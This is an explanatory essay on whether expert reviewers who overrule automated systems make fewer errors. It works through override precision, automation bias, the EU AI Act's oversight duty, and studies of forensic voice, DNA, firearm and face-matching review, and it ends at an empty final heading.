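# When expert reviewers overrule the machine: disagreement as a test of human oversight of AI

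## What a disagreement between reviewer and machine can show

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people monitor a software system and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Often, the software examines a case and flags a benefit payment that looks wrong, for example, or scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and an expert decides what to do. When the two disagree, the expert's decision usually stands. Forensic laboratories, for example, commonly give the examiner's conclusion precedence over the program's. Organisations and lawmakers treat giving experts the last word as a safeguard, but does it protect against error?

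European law relies on the idea that disagreement between reviewer and machine can show human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, their overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" a system's output and to remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The duty is not yet in force. The rules for the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

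A rule book or case log can show that a reviewer's answer overrides the machine's, but not that it is correct. Checking that requires establishing the truth of the case independently of both. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they warn that overseers can introduce errors as well as remove them. Research on alarm systems supports this warning. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, most studies find that people use an alarm's advice less than they should, and that when a person makes the final decision with an alarm's help, the two often tell real problems from harmless ones less well than the alarm would alone.

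Reviewers can have the formal power to overrule a machine but little practical ability to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an algorithm that Poland's employment service used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. A low number of overrides in such an office would not show that the algorithm was accurate.

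### The possible outcomes

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer's job as a problem of signal detection, the theory of how observers pick out a signal from noise. The basic step in that theory is to cross-tabulate what was there with what the observer reported. When a machine is involved, there are three yes-or-no facts to cross-tabulate: whether the item contains an error, whether the machine flagged it as suspect or needing action, and whether the reviewer went along with the machine. A reviewer overrides the machine by replacing its output with a different one, and defers to it by accepting the output, with or without checking it.

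The table below shows the eight combinations for an invented batch of 1,000 items, 100 of them defective. The machine flags 80 of the defective items and wrongly flags 90 sound ones.

| Machine | Item | Reviewer | Items | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Defective | Upholds flag | 64 | Defect caught |
| Flag | Defective | Overrides | 16 | Defect missed |
| Flag | Sound | Upholds flag | 27 | False alarm |
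| Flag | Sound | Overrides | 63 | Sound item cleared |
| No flag | Defective | Accepts | 18 | Defect missed |
| No flag | Defective | Overrides | 2 | Defect caught |
| No flag | Sound | Accepts | 810 | Sound item passed |
| No flag | Sound | Overrides | 0 | False alarm |

The override rate is the share of the machine's outputs that the reviewer replaces. Here the reviewer replaced 79 of 170 flags (46%) but only 2 of 830 unflagged items (about 0.2%). This gap is a disagreement asymmetry, which is a difference in how often, or how correctly, people overrule a machine depending on the direction of its output.

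Override precision is the share of overrides in which the human was right. For the overridden flags, it is 63/79, or about 80%. *UserHarness* (2026) uses the same term, calculated the same way, for one AI model overruling the output of another procedure. The detection rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer, a machine or the two together catch. It fell from 80% for the machine alone to 66% after the review.

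| | Machine alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed | 20 | 34 |
| False alarms | 90 | 27 |
| Total errors | 110 | 61 |

The reviewer was right in four out of five overrides and removed nearly half of all errors, but the number of missed defects rose from 20 to 34, which is 70% more than the software would have missed by itself. A manager who saw only the first two figures would think well of the review.

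Override precision also depends on the machine. In this batch, 90 of the 170 flags are false, so a reviewer who dismissed flags at random would be right 53% of the time, which makes 80% less impressive than it looks. Suppose the developers improve the machine until it wrongly flags only 10 sound items, and the reviewer still dismisses 20% of true flags and 70% of false ones. The overrides then consist of 16 mistakes and 7 corrections. Precision drops to 30%, although the reviewer is as good at telling true flags from false ones as before, and review now raises total errors from 30 to 39. Override precision measured with one version of a system is therefore a poor guide to precision with the next.

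When a reviewer and a machine give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. The batch has 81 of these discordant cases, made up of 79 flags the reviewer overrode and 2 defects the reviewer found unprompted. The reviewer is right in 65 and wrong in 16, and the difference, 49, equals the fall in total errors from 110 to 61. So someone who establishes the truth in every discordant case can work out whether the reviewer's final decisions contain fewer errors than the machine's output, and by how many, without reopening the other 919 items.

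This method cannot show how many errors remain, because a log of overrides omits the items on which the reviewer and the machine agreed but were both wrong. There were 45 such items. The reviewer upheld 27 false flags and passed 18 defects that the machine had also missed. These account for almost three quarters of the 61 errors left at the end.

### When an override pays

Counting errors treats a missed defect and a false alarm as equally bad, which they seldom are. Let c_M be the cost of a missed defect, c_F the cost of a false alarm and p the override precision for flags. With probability p an overridden flag was false, and the override saves c_F. With probability 1 − p the flag was true, and the override turns a caught defect into a missed one at a cost of c_M. Overriding pays on average if

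p × c_F > (1 − p) × c_M, which is the same as p > c_M / (c_M + c_F).

In the example, the 63 correct overrides save 63 c_F and the 16 mistaken ones cost 16 c_M. Overruling flags therefore lowers the total cost only if a missed defect costs less than 63/16, or about 3.9, times as much as a false alarm. Crediting the reviewer with the two extra defects raises this break-even ratio to 63/14, or 4.5, for the whole review. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the required precision is 10/11, about 91%, so a reviewer who is right 80% of the time does harm by overruling flags.

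When the reviewer instead reports a defect that the machine did not flag, the two costs swap places in the formula, and the required precision is c_F / (c_M + c_F). With the same ten-to-one costs, that is only 9%. To keep total cost down, a reviewer should therefore dismiss flags very reluctantly and report new suspected defects freely. A single override precision for both kinds of decision would hide whether the reviewer does this.

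The condition applies to overrides as a group. A reviewer whose average precision is above the threshold may still do more harm than good with the dismissals they are least certain of, and would do better to uphold those flags. The weight given to each kind of error is also a judgement. People who agree on every number in the table can disagree about whether the review was worthwhile, because one thinks a missed tumour is as bad as two needless recalls and another thinks it is as bad as fifty.

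### Compliance, reliance and automation bias

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems, has long separated the response to an alarm from the response to its absence. Joachim Meyer proposed the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and later built a conceptual analysis on it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not acting, and usually not checking, while it is silent. In the batch of 1,000, compliance concerns the 170 flagged items and reliance the 830 unflagged ones. A sensible reviewer would treat the two groups differently, since fewer than half of the flags are right while 97.6% of the unflagged items are sound.

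Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how compliance and reliance respond to different kinds of machine error. Thirty-two students steered a cursor with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Participants knew beforehand which kind of error to expect, and learned after each trial whether they had been right.

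The students whose alarm was prone to false alarms agreed with 93% of its true alarms and 35% of its false ones. At those rates, an average participant dismissed about 21 false alarms and 3 true ones, so roughly 88% of the overrides were correct (the override precision). Yet the group distinguished failures from normal readings less well than the students who had no alarm (a sensitivity score of 2.04 against 3.03). Some of their errors were false alarms that they accepted. The students whose alarm was prone to misses accepted its silence in only 5% of the failures it missed, because they knew it often missed failures and watched the gauge themselves.

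False alarms in this experiment also weakened reliance. The students whose alarm was prone to false alarms steered worse even while it was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. Misses had no comparable effect on compliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage to trust in the whole system because they are easier to notice than misses. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made the two kinds of error equally noticeable in a simulated drone task with 68 participants. Compliance was then higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance higher with the one prone to false alarms, as one would expect if people respond sensibly to each kind of error. This fits the explanation, though the tasks differed in other ways. In ordinary work the two kinds are rarely equally noticeable, because a reviewer who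 investigates a false flag discovers that it was false, while nothing comparable happens after a miss.

Too much compliance and too much reliance are the two forms of automation bias, the tendency to act on a machine's output, or on the lack of a warning, with too little checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka calls the two resulting mistakes commission errors, where people follow a wrong directive despite contrary information, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the aid did not report it.

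Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce, and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. In a simplified flight simulation, 40 students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses, and 40 had only the instruments. The students with the aid knew that the instruments were all accurate and that the aid was not. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students with only the instruments. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average.

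The students relied on the aid's silence even though they underestimated its reliability, guessing that it reported about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Their reliance is therefore hard to attribute to excessive faith in the machine. Students still did better overall with the aid, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it. Across this experiment and the gauge experiment, students missed about 40% of the events that a mostly reliable aid failed to report, and 5% of those that a mostly useless one did. The experiments differed in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that reviewers are least likely to find a machine's misses when those misses are rare. This is a problem for oversight, because developers of good systems try to make misses rare.

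Professional experience only partly protects reviewers from a machine's wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with category suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the results show how readers respond to bad advice, not how often a real product would mislead them.

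A similar weakness appears when designers call on people only for cases that are hard for a machine. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, of which it had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. The model's help raised people's accuracy well above their unaided level on the questions it had got right. It brought no meaningful gain on those it had got wrong, where an independent human answer would have been most valuable.

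Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that two-person crews did no better than people working alone on either. The AI Act calls for awareness of the bias and, for remote biometric identification, generally forbids action until two people have confirmed the match. These two people must verify the match separately, which the crews did not do, so the result is a reason to take care over how they work but does not prove that the rule will fail. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for putting the duty on the companies that provide a system and neglecting the design and working conditions that produce the bias.

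Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, a conceptual paper on clinical software, propose a separate name, "AI Omission Trust", for the habit of reading the absence of an alert as reassurance. If a doctor misses a diagnosis after the software raised no alert, the incident record shows the doctor's mistake but not the software's involvement. They also argue that one standard remedy, an independent first judgement that the reviewer records before seeing the machine's output, cannot work here because without an alert there is no moment at which to demand one. This argument seems too strong. It holds if reviewers record a judgement only for flagged cases, but a hospital could ask for one on every case, before anyone knows whether the software has raised an alert, although the time this takes is an obstacle.

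### Machines that check and machines that produce

So far, the machine has checked work or cases that exist independently of it and flagged some of them. The reviewer must accept or reject each flag, and a rejection leaves a disagreement on file that someone can investigate later. Unflagged items get whatever scrutiny the workflow provides. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment reviews in the main US food-assistance programme, shows how much the workflow can matter. In its combined design, cases that the AI flags go to a reviewer and receive no ordinary review afterwards, while unflagged cases remain eligible for one. The design therefore performs worse when reviewers fail to correct a flagged error than when the AI misses one. When the rate of successful correction is lowered from 80% to 60%, 24 jurisdictions reach the programme's target, compared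 with 27 when reviewers correct every real error the AI flags.

A machine can also produce the work under review, as when it writes code, drafts a report or labels a document. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studies a typical case, in which an AI system suggests labels for documents and human annotators review and correct them. No item is marked as suspect, and each suggested label stands unless the annotator finds something wrong with it. The record of disagreements therefore depends on the ability and attention of the annotators whose reviewing is being assessed. In this study, people's attitudes towards AI predicted their performance better than their demographic characteristics did.

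The difference affects how useful override precision is. Suppose a machine has produced all 1,000 items, 100 are again defective, and the reviewer finds defects at the same rate as the earlier reviewer found unflagged ones, 2 in 20. The reviewer catches 10 defects and misses 90. If the reviewer raises no false objections, override precision is 100% and the detection rate is 10%. The rate of 2 in 20 is an assumption, and a reviewer who expects no warnings might look harder, as the students without an aid did in Skitka's simulation. But those students had accurate instruments to read, while a reviewer of generated code or text often has only the machine's own output and whatever sources there is time to consult.

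A small number of overrides is much harder to interpret when the machine produces the material under review. Ten corrections in 1,000 items could mean that the machine made ten errors and the reviewer found them all, or that it made 100 and the reviewer found a tenth of them. These cases call for opposite responses. To tell them apart, someone has to re-examine items the reviewer accepted, or plant known errors in the material and measure whether reviewers find them.

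## Forensic laboratories: whose conclusion stands when examiner and software conflict

In a criminal case that depends on a recording, such as a tapped telephone call, a court may want to know whether the voice is the suspect's. Forensic speaker comparison addresses this by comparing the recording with one in which the suspect is known to be speaking. An examiner and a computer program can analyse the same two recordings, so a laboratory can get conflicting answers.

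### How examiners and software compare voices

The Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), a government laboratory, uses both approaches and has published a fairly detailed account of them. Its examiners carry out an auditory-acoustic analysis, the most common method worldwide according to NFI's *Vergelijkend spraakonderzoek* (2016). They listen to the recordings, note features of speech and language that help tell speakers apart, and interpret the similarities and differences. NFI's *Vergelijkend Spraakonderzoek door mens en machine* (2025) gives examples such as a high or creaky voice, speaking rate, a lisped "s", an accent and the number of "uh"s.

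Where possible, the examiners add a blind grouping task, in which one practitioner prepares samples from the recordings and another sorts them by speaker without knowing which recording each came from. Morrison and Enzinger (2019) also describe this procedure in *Introduction to forensic voice comparison*, but they write that some practitioners, perhaps most, listen only to the two recordings in the case and rely on training and experience to judge whether the differences indicate one speaker or two.

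NFI's *Automatische sprekervergelijking* (2021) describes how the software compares voices, using the version of Oxford Wave Research's VOCALISE that the laboratory had at the time. The program extracts numerical features from the sound of the voice alone, independent of the words spoken, and gives the pair of recordings a similarity score, usually between −5 and 5. A higher score means greater similarity, but the score can't be interpreted by itself because it also depends on the type of recording, the language and the amount of speech. A score that is high when comparing a telephone tap with a police interview may be low when comparing two telephone taps.

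To interpret the score, the examiner runs the program on recordings of test speakers whose identities the laboratory knows. If the case involves two Dutch telephone taps with 30 and 45 seconds of speech, the examiner selects test pairs with the same characteristics and shortens them where necessary. Some pairs contain the same speaker twice and others contain two different speakers, which gives two distributions of scores. If the distributions overlap heavily, the program cannot tell speakers apart in those conditions, and the laboratory does not use it in the case. Otherwise, the examiner works out how typical the case score is of each distribution and divides one result by the other:

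LR = f(s | same speaker) / f(s | different speakers)

In this formula, s is the case score and f is the height of the relevant curve at that score. LR, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is.

In NFI's illustration, most same-speaker scores lie around 2, most different-speaker scores lie around −2, and the case score is about 1.5. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, the likelihood ratio would be about 14. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the suspect is the speaker equal this ratio multiplied by the odds before anyone considered the voice evidence, so they would be 14 to 1 only if the earlier odds were even. If the suspect was initially one of 101 equally likely speakers, a ratio of 14 raises the probability from about 1% to about 12%.

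An examiner and a program that both report likelihood ratios can disagree in two ways. They can support opposite hypotheses, with one ratio above 1 and the other below it, or they can support the same hypothesis with very different strength. A court might treat a ratio of 14 quite differently from one of 10,000. The number of discordant cases in a laboratory therefore depends on how large a difference the laboratory counts as a conflict.

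### How the Dutch laboratory weighs two results

Before combining the two methods, NFI's examiners repeat the software comparison with slightly different choices, such as fewer test speakers. They use the results' order of magnitude in the conclusion if the results are similar, and treat the results with more caution if they vary widely.

Under NFI's published method, either the human analysis or the software analysis can carry more weight, depending on the case, and there is no rule that the human analysis prevails. Examiners consider how suitable the recordings are for each method, how closely the test recordings match the conditions of the case, and how familiar they are with that kind of speech. They also consider how stable the software's results were and how well each method has performed in validation tests.

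According to NFI's *Automatic Speaker Comparison*, the laboratory runs the software only alongside an expert's evaluation, and experts still form the final conclusion by interpreting both results. *Automatic speaker comparison*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists this combination of results as the system's "human intervention". Human judgement therefore prevails at NFI in the sense that a person decides how to weigh the two results, but what the examiner hears does not always outrank what the software calculates. An expert who accepts the software's result over their own listening has also exercised judgement, although a count of overrides would not include that decision.

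*How we use automatic speaker comparison in forensic practice* (van der Vloed and Cambier-Langeveld, 2023) identifies how to deal with conflicting results as an important issue, and also discusses an appeal case in which the defence challenged the reliability of a speaker comparison. Likelihood ratios show part of the difficulty. Suppose the software gives a ratio of 14 in favour of the same speaker, while the examiner thinks the observed features are five times more probable if the speakers are different. If the two results were independent, multiplying 14 by 1/5 would give 2.8, which is weak support for the same speaker.

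But both results come from the same recordings and partly reflect the same properties of the voice, so multiplying them may count some of the evidence twice. The examiner's figure is an opinion, whereas the software's comes from a comparison with test speakers. NFI offers criteria for weighing the two but no formula. An examiner can therefore discount a method that suits the recordings poorly, but it is hard for an outsider to check whether the examiner resolved a conflict well.

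Human decisions also determine whether a conflict can arise, because recordings that fail NFI's checks never get both an examiner's result and a software result. At intake, NFI checks whether there is enough good audio, whether the person is speaking normally, whether the laboratory can work with the language and whether the recordings are too different to compare. It then decides separately whether the software is suitable.

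### What surveys of practice record

The best-known figures on overrides in this field come from *International Practices in Forensic Speaker Comparisons*, Gold and French's survey of 39 laboratories and individual practitioners in 23 countries, which used data from 2017. Everyone who used an automatic system also used human analysis. Of these users, 64.3% said their system let them override its rejection of a recording. One user never accepted the system's evaluation, and four never or almost never overrode it.

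These answers show that habits varied widely, but the numbers are small because only some of the 39 respondents used automatic systems. The 64.3% also refers specifically to overriding the software's rejection of a recording, which makes the program analyse material it would otherwise have excluded. That is different from concluding that two voices match when the software's score is evidence against a match.

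Practice has changed since 2017. In the conference abstracts of the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics (IAFPA, 2026), Kelly and Alexander of Oxford Wave Research write that forensic laboratories in over 30 countries use VOCALISE. They add that automatic speaker recognition has no unified forensic standards, that European guidelines from 2015 need updating, and that the dissolution of a US working group has hindered efforts there. The programme lists a newer survey of practitioners' methods by Buckley, McDougall and Rhodes.

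The training of the person who makes the final decision varies too. A comparison of Brazil and Paraguay in the same IAFPA volume includes another survey of practitioners. In Brazil's official forensic institutes, the people who compare voices include specialists trained in information technology, engineering and biology. In Paraguay, general forensic experts with undergraduate training do almost all of this work. A finding that trained phoneticians can correct the software would not automatically apply to these examiners.

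### DNA mixtures and the missing second opinion

DNA laboratories face a different kind of conflict, because an analyst often has no figure of their own to set against the software's. A stain may contain DNA from several people. At each location that the laboratory tests, a person has two variants of a stretch of DNA, and a mixture can show several variants at once. Some are too faint to detect, and artefacts of the test can look like real variants. Probabilistic genotyping software considers the genetic profiles that could have produced the mixture and weights them by how well they explain the data. In simplified form, the likelihood ratio at one location is

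LR = w(s) / Σ w(g) p(g)

where w(g) is the weight for a possible genotype g (a pair of variants), p(g) is the frequency of that genotype in the population and s is the suspect's genotype. The sum covers every genotype that could explain the data.

Suppose only two genotypes fit the stain at one location. The suspect's has a weight of 0.6 and a frequency of 5%, and the other has a weight of 0.4 and a frequency of 10%. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10), or about 8.6. The software multiplies the ratios from all the locations, so 20 locations like this one would give a result above 10^18. An analyst who sees that many of the suspect's variants are missing from the stain has reason to doubt a very high ratio, but cannot work out an alternative by eye.

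Pullen-Blasnik, Eyal and Weissenbach (2024), in *"Is your accuser me, or is it the software?"*, interviewed analysts about such software and found that they described it in two conflicting ways. Sometimes it was merely a tool on which their authority did not depend, and sometimes it was indispensable statistical backing that they needed to settle conflicts and reach a final decision. In court, analysts can use the first description to answer the objection that a machine has decided the case, and the second to answer the objection that the conclusion is only one person's opinion.

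The two descriptions imply opposite responses to a result that looks wrong. An analyst can set the result aside if the software is merely a tool, but has no number to report after rejecting it if the software provides the statistical basis for the conclusion.

Analysts can also take a middle course by checking the inputs, such as the assumed number of people in the mixture, correcting any mistake and running the program again. This is sensible, but if the new result agrees with the analyst, the original disagreement may go uncounted. Rechecking only surprising results also introduces a bias, because wrong results that fit analysts' expectations go unchecked.

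### Which side has to justify itself

*Implementation of algorithms in pattern and impression evidence* (Swofford and Champod, 2021) proposes six levels of algorithm use, numbered 0 to 5. The expert's opinion is the main basis for the conclusion at levels 0 to 2, and the algorithm becomes the main basis from level 3 up.

The level determines whose conclusion stands by default. If the examiner uses no algorithm, no conflict can arise. In the rest of the lower half, a conflicting result may prompt the expert to look again, but the expert's opinion stands unless they change it. In the upper half, the algorithm's result stands unless the expert has good grounds for rejecting it. As a laboratory moves towards full automation, there is less independent human opinion to conflict with the software.

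NFI's speaker comparison does not fit neatly into either half, because the method given more weight can change from case to case. DNA mixture software seems to belong in the upper half, because it produces the number that the analyst reports, but analysts who call it merely a tool are describing the lower half. The difference matters when a defence lawyer asks why the laboratory did or did not reject a result.

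The scale describes how laboratories use algorithms, but a laboratory's choice of level is not evidence of an algorithm's accuracy. A laboratory could give an excellent algorithm a minor role because courts are used to hearing from experts, or rely mainly on a poor one because it is cheap. According to OSAC (2023), a US forensic standards organisation, forensic speaker recognition exists mainly to give courts and other legal bodies an expert's opinion. This helps explain why a person signs the conclusion.

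### Whether examiners have earned precedence

NFI's documents, the survey by Gold and French and the interviews with DNA analysts cover whose view prevails when examiners and software disagree, or how people describe that choice, but they don't measure how often the examiners are right. Face-matching experiments can measure this directly because the researchers know whether each pair of faces shows the same person, but in casework the truth is often unknown.

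The closest forensic evidence comes from firearms. Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues (2020), in *Firearm examination*, tested whether 73 examiners and a computer-based method could tell if the same gun had marked the fired cartridge cases in each of 48 sets. The computer was right for 94.4% of same-gun comparisons and more than 91.7% of different-gun comparisons. The examiners were right for more than 95.3% and more than 86.2%, respectively. They did about as well as the computer on same-gun comparisons, but their lower bound was worse on different-gun comparisons.

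These figures do not single out the comparisons on which examiner and computer disagreed, but they allow a rough calculation. If we treat the reported minimums as exact and assume that the examiner and the computer make their errors independently, the expected disagreements in 1,000 same-gun and 1,000 different-gun comparisons are as follows.

| Examiner's answer | Computer's answer | Examiner right | Computer right | Examiner's share |
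|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | Different guns | 53 | 127 | 29% |
| Different guns | Same gun | 72 | 44 | 62% |

On these assumptions, an examiner who insisted on a match against the computer would usually be wrong, and one who rejected the computer's match would usually be right. This large disagreement asymmetry depends on the mix of cases. If 80% of the comparisons involved the same gun, the examiner would be right in about 63% of the conflicts where only the examiner saw a match, and in only 29% of those where only the computer did. Even a laboratory that knew both error rates would need some idea of how often its comparisons involve the same gun to choose a sensible rule.

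Whether an examiner should overrule the computer also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that wrongly linking a gun to a crime is ten times as bad as missing a true link. Under the override threshold worked out earlier, an examiner should then overrule the computer to declare a match only if such decisions are right more than 91% of the time. Both 29% and 63% are well below that threshold.

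The real figures could differ considerably, because the true rates may be above the reported minimums and the examiners were reluctant to decide difficult comparisons, although they were mostly right when they did. A fair test would have the examiners and the software answer the same questions, or would count refusals separately. The assumption that their errors are independent has some support. Mattijssen and colleagues found that the computer's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' ratings of the evidence for same-gun comparisons, and almost not at all for different-gun ones.

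That low correlation is also a reason not to give either side automatic precedence. It suggests that the examiners and the computer were responding to different information, and the researchers conclude that combining the two could improve accuracy. Always following the examiner discards the computer's contribution whenever they disagree. Letting the examiner's confidence decide would not solve the problem, because the examiners' numerical ratings showed clear signs of overconfidence. Mattijssen and colleagues suggest studying whether feedback on performance would help.

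In speaker comparison, even the overall accuracy of the human method is uncertain. Hughes and colleagues write in the IAFPA (2025) conference abstracts that no one had carried out a large-scale validation of the auditory-acoustic method with realistic procedures and materials. NFI says that the software makes the final judgement more objective because the laboratory can measure the software's performance. One of NFI's criteria for weighing the methods is how well each has been tested. That criterion alone would favour the software, but tests on good recordings are weak evidence of its accuracy on poor ones.

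Hughes and colleagues were running a validation exercise to fill this gap. Two experienced analysts worked through 40 comparisons. The researchers included review by a second expert because they regard it as essential to the method. A single comparison can take 10 to 15 hours or more, so they dropped the preparatory phase and supplied transcripts. They chose typical recordings with at least 45 seconds of speech and compared only speakers with the same accent.

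An exercise of this size can give a first estimate of accuracy but little information about conflicts between the analyst and the software. If each made independent errors in 5% of cases, they would disagree on only about four of the 40 comparisons. Conflicts may also be more common in the short or noisy recordings that the exercise leaves out. To learn which is usually right when they disagree, researchers would need many more recordings with known speakers, or a set of recordings likely to produce disagreement.

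Laboratories can more easily measure whether human experts agree with each other. At the Forensic Voice Centre in York, a reporting analyst and a checker each form a conclusion in every voice comparison. Rhodes and colleagues, also writing for IAFPA in 2025, describe a study of how often these conclusions match. The UK's forensic regulator accepts compatibility with other practitioners' results as one form of validation for expert opinion. Such agreement shows that a method is consistent, but two experts with the same training can make the same mistake. The centre therefore also tests its staff and tools on recordings where it already knows who is speaking.

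Override precision depends on the machine, so it would need to be measured again as the software changes. Kelly and Alexander compared an established type of speaker recognition model with three newer ones on three UK databases. The older model remained competitive when a comparison involved telephone recordings, but the newer ones did better when both recordings came from microphones. NFI expects to switch programs if another performs better in validation.

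Cloned voices could lead the examiner and the software to make the same error. In the 2026 IAFPA abstracts, Gerlach, Sagasti and Alexander report using a freely available offline program to clone the voices of seven speakers. For the speaker whose results they show, the cloned and real recordings overlapped heavily both in VOCALISE's similarity scores and in the vocal resonances that phoneticians measure. If a criminal used such a clone to impersonate someone, the examiner and the software might both conclude that the impersonated person was speaking, and the case would not appear in any record of disagreements. The researchers recommend making deepfake detection part of the forensic analysis.

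## Face matching and lie detection: people allowed to overrule a more accurate system

In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five experiments to find out how well members of the public, recruited online, oversee a face recognition system. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods for all five before collecting data.

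### Overruling an accurate face-matching system

Each participant judged two sets of 84 pairs of faces, and half of the pairs in each set showed the same person. Participants judged the first set alone. For the second set, most saw the computer's answer, "same" or "different", below each pair, while a control group saw that the computer was offline. Participants gave the final answer, and the instructions told them to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong. In four of the five experiments, they also knew exactly how accurate the computer was.

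The computer's answers came from a real face recognition program that had classified all 168 pairs correctly. Participants would have had nothing to correct, so Carragher and Hancock reversed some of its answers, usually on the pairs where the program had come closest to a mistake.

| Simulated system | System alone | People alone | People with system | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
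| Gives an answer only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | At most 13% |
| Adds a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% | At most 15% |
| Accuracy disclosed | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | At most 31% |
| Accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | At most 28% |
| Errs on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | At most 36% |
| Errs on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% | At most 36% |
| Poor system, accuracy disclosed | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% | At least 63% |
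| Poor system, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% | At least 64% |

The last column is calculated from the others. In the first row, the system made two errors in 84 pairs, while participants using it made about 14. If they corrected both of the system's errors, they must have overturned about 14 of its correct answers, so only 2 of about 16 overrides were right. If they corrected neither, all of their roughly 12 overrides were wrong. In either case, they overturned between 14% and 17% of the system's correct answers.

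An accurate system raised people's accuracy by about 7 to 10 percentage points, but all six groups that had one did worse than the system would have done alone. Most of their overrides must therefore have been mistakes.

With the poor system, most overrides were right. The participants came from the same population and were about as good at matching faces, so the difference in override precision was due to the machine. The poor system barely changed their accuracy, even when they knew only that it would be right on "most" pairs.

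Carragher and Hancock tried to improve the partnership by showing people the system's similarity score and telling them how accurate it was, but neither made a significant difference. They expected people to outperform a system whose errors were obvious, so in one condition they reversed its answers on pairs that at least 89% of earlier participants had judged correctly without help. People still did worse than the system alone, and their accuracy on those easy pairs fell when the system gave the wrong answer. This result is more troubling than a failure on hard pairs, because catching obvious errors is one of the main reasons for having a person check these systems.

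People and the real program also tended to do badly on the same pairs, which leaves a reviewer poorly placed to correct the program's mistakes. For photographs of the same person, the correlation between human accuracy and the program's similarity score was 0.56. For photographs of different people it was weaker, at −0.27, and negative because a high score wrongly suggests a match.

*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) compared these results with statistical models of how two judges might combine their information. The participants performed most like the least efficient models.

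### How many errors people correct, and at what price

In a follow-up experiment, 160 people used a simulated system that made two errors in 40 pairs, an accuracy of 95%. Their accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, again short of the system's. On average, they corrected 1.1 of its two errors (56%) and overturned 2.6 of its 38 correct answers (7%). About 30% of their overrides were right.

Correcting more than half of the errors while spoiling only 7% of the correct answers sounds like a good trade. It was a bad one because the system had so many more correct answers to spoil. If a is the system's accuracy, c the share of its errors that people correct and u the share of its correct answers that they overturn, review reduces the number of errors only if

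(1 − a) × c > a × u.

If the system is 95% accurate (a) and people catch 56% of its errors (c), they can overturn at most about 2.9% of its correct answers (u) without lowering overall accuracy. For a reviewer who catches every error, the limit is 5.3%. If the system is 99.9% accurate, that reviewer's limit falls to 0.1%, or one correct answer in a thousand.

The 130 participants who said beforehand that they trusted the system gained more accuracy from using it than the 30 who did not (a median of 10 percentage points against 6.25), but they corrected fewer of its errors (1.06 out of two against 1.33). On the same pairs without the computer's answer, both groups got about 1.55 out of two right. Encouraging reviewers to trust an accurate system would probably raise their overall accuracy but make them less likely to correct its mistakes.

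Individual results also varied widely. Fifteen of the 160 people scored 100% with the system's help, and another 22 beat it by one pair. Eight of those who equalled its accuracy had corrected both of its errors but overturned two correct answers. The people who equalled or beat the system were better at matching faces without it (85.7% accurate, against 79.2% for the rest), which suggests that employers could select good reviewers. But the system made only two errors, so some perfect scores may have been luck, and a second test would be needed to see whether the same people could repeat them.

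### When mismatches are rare

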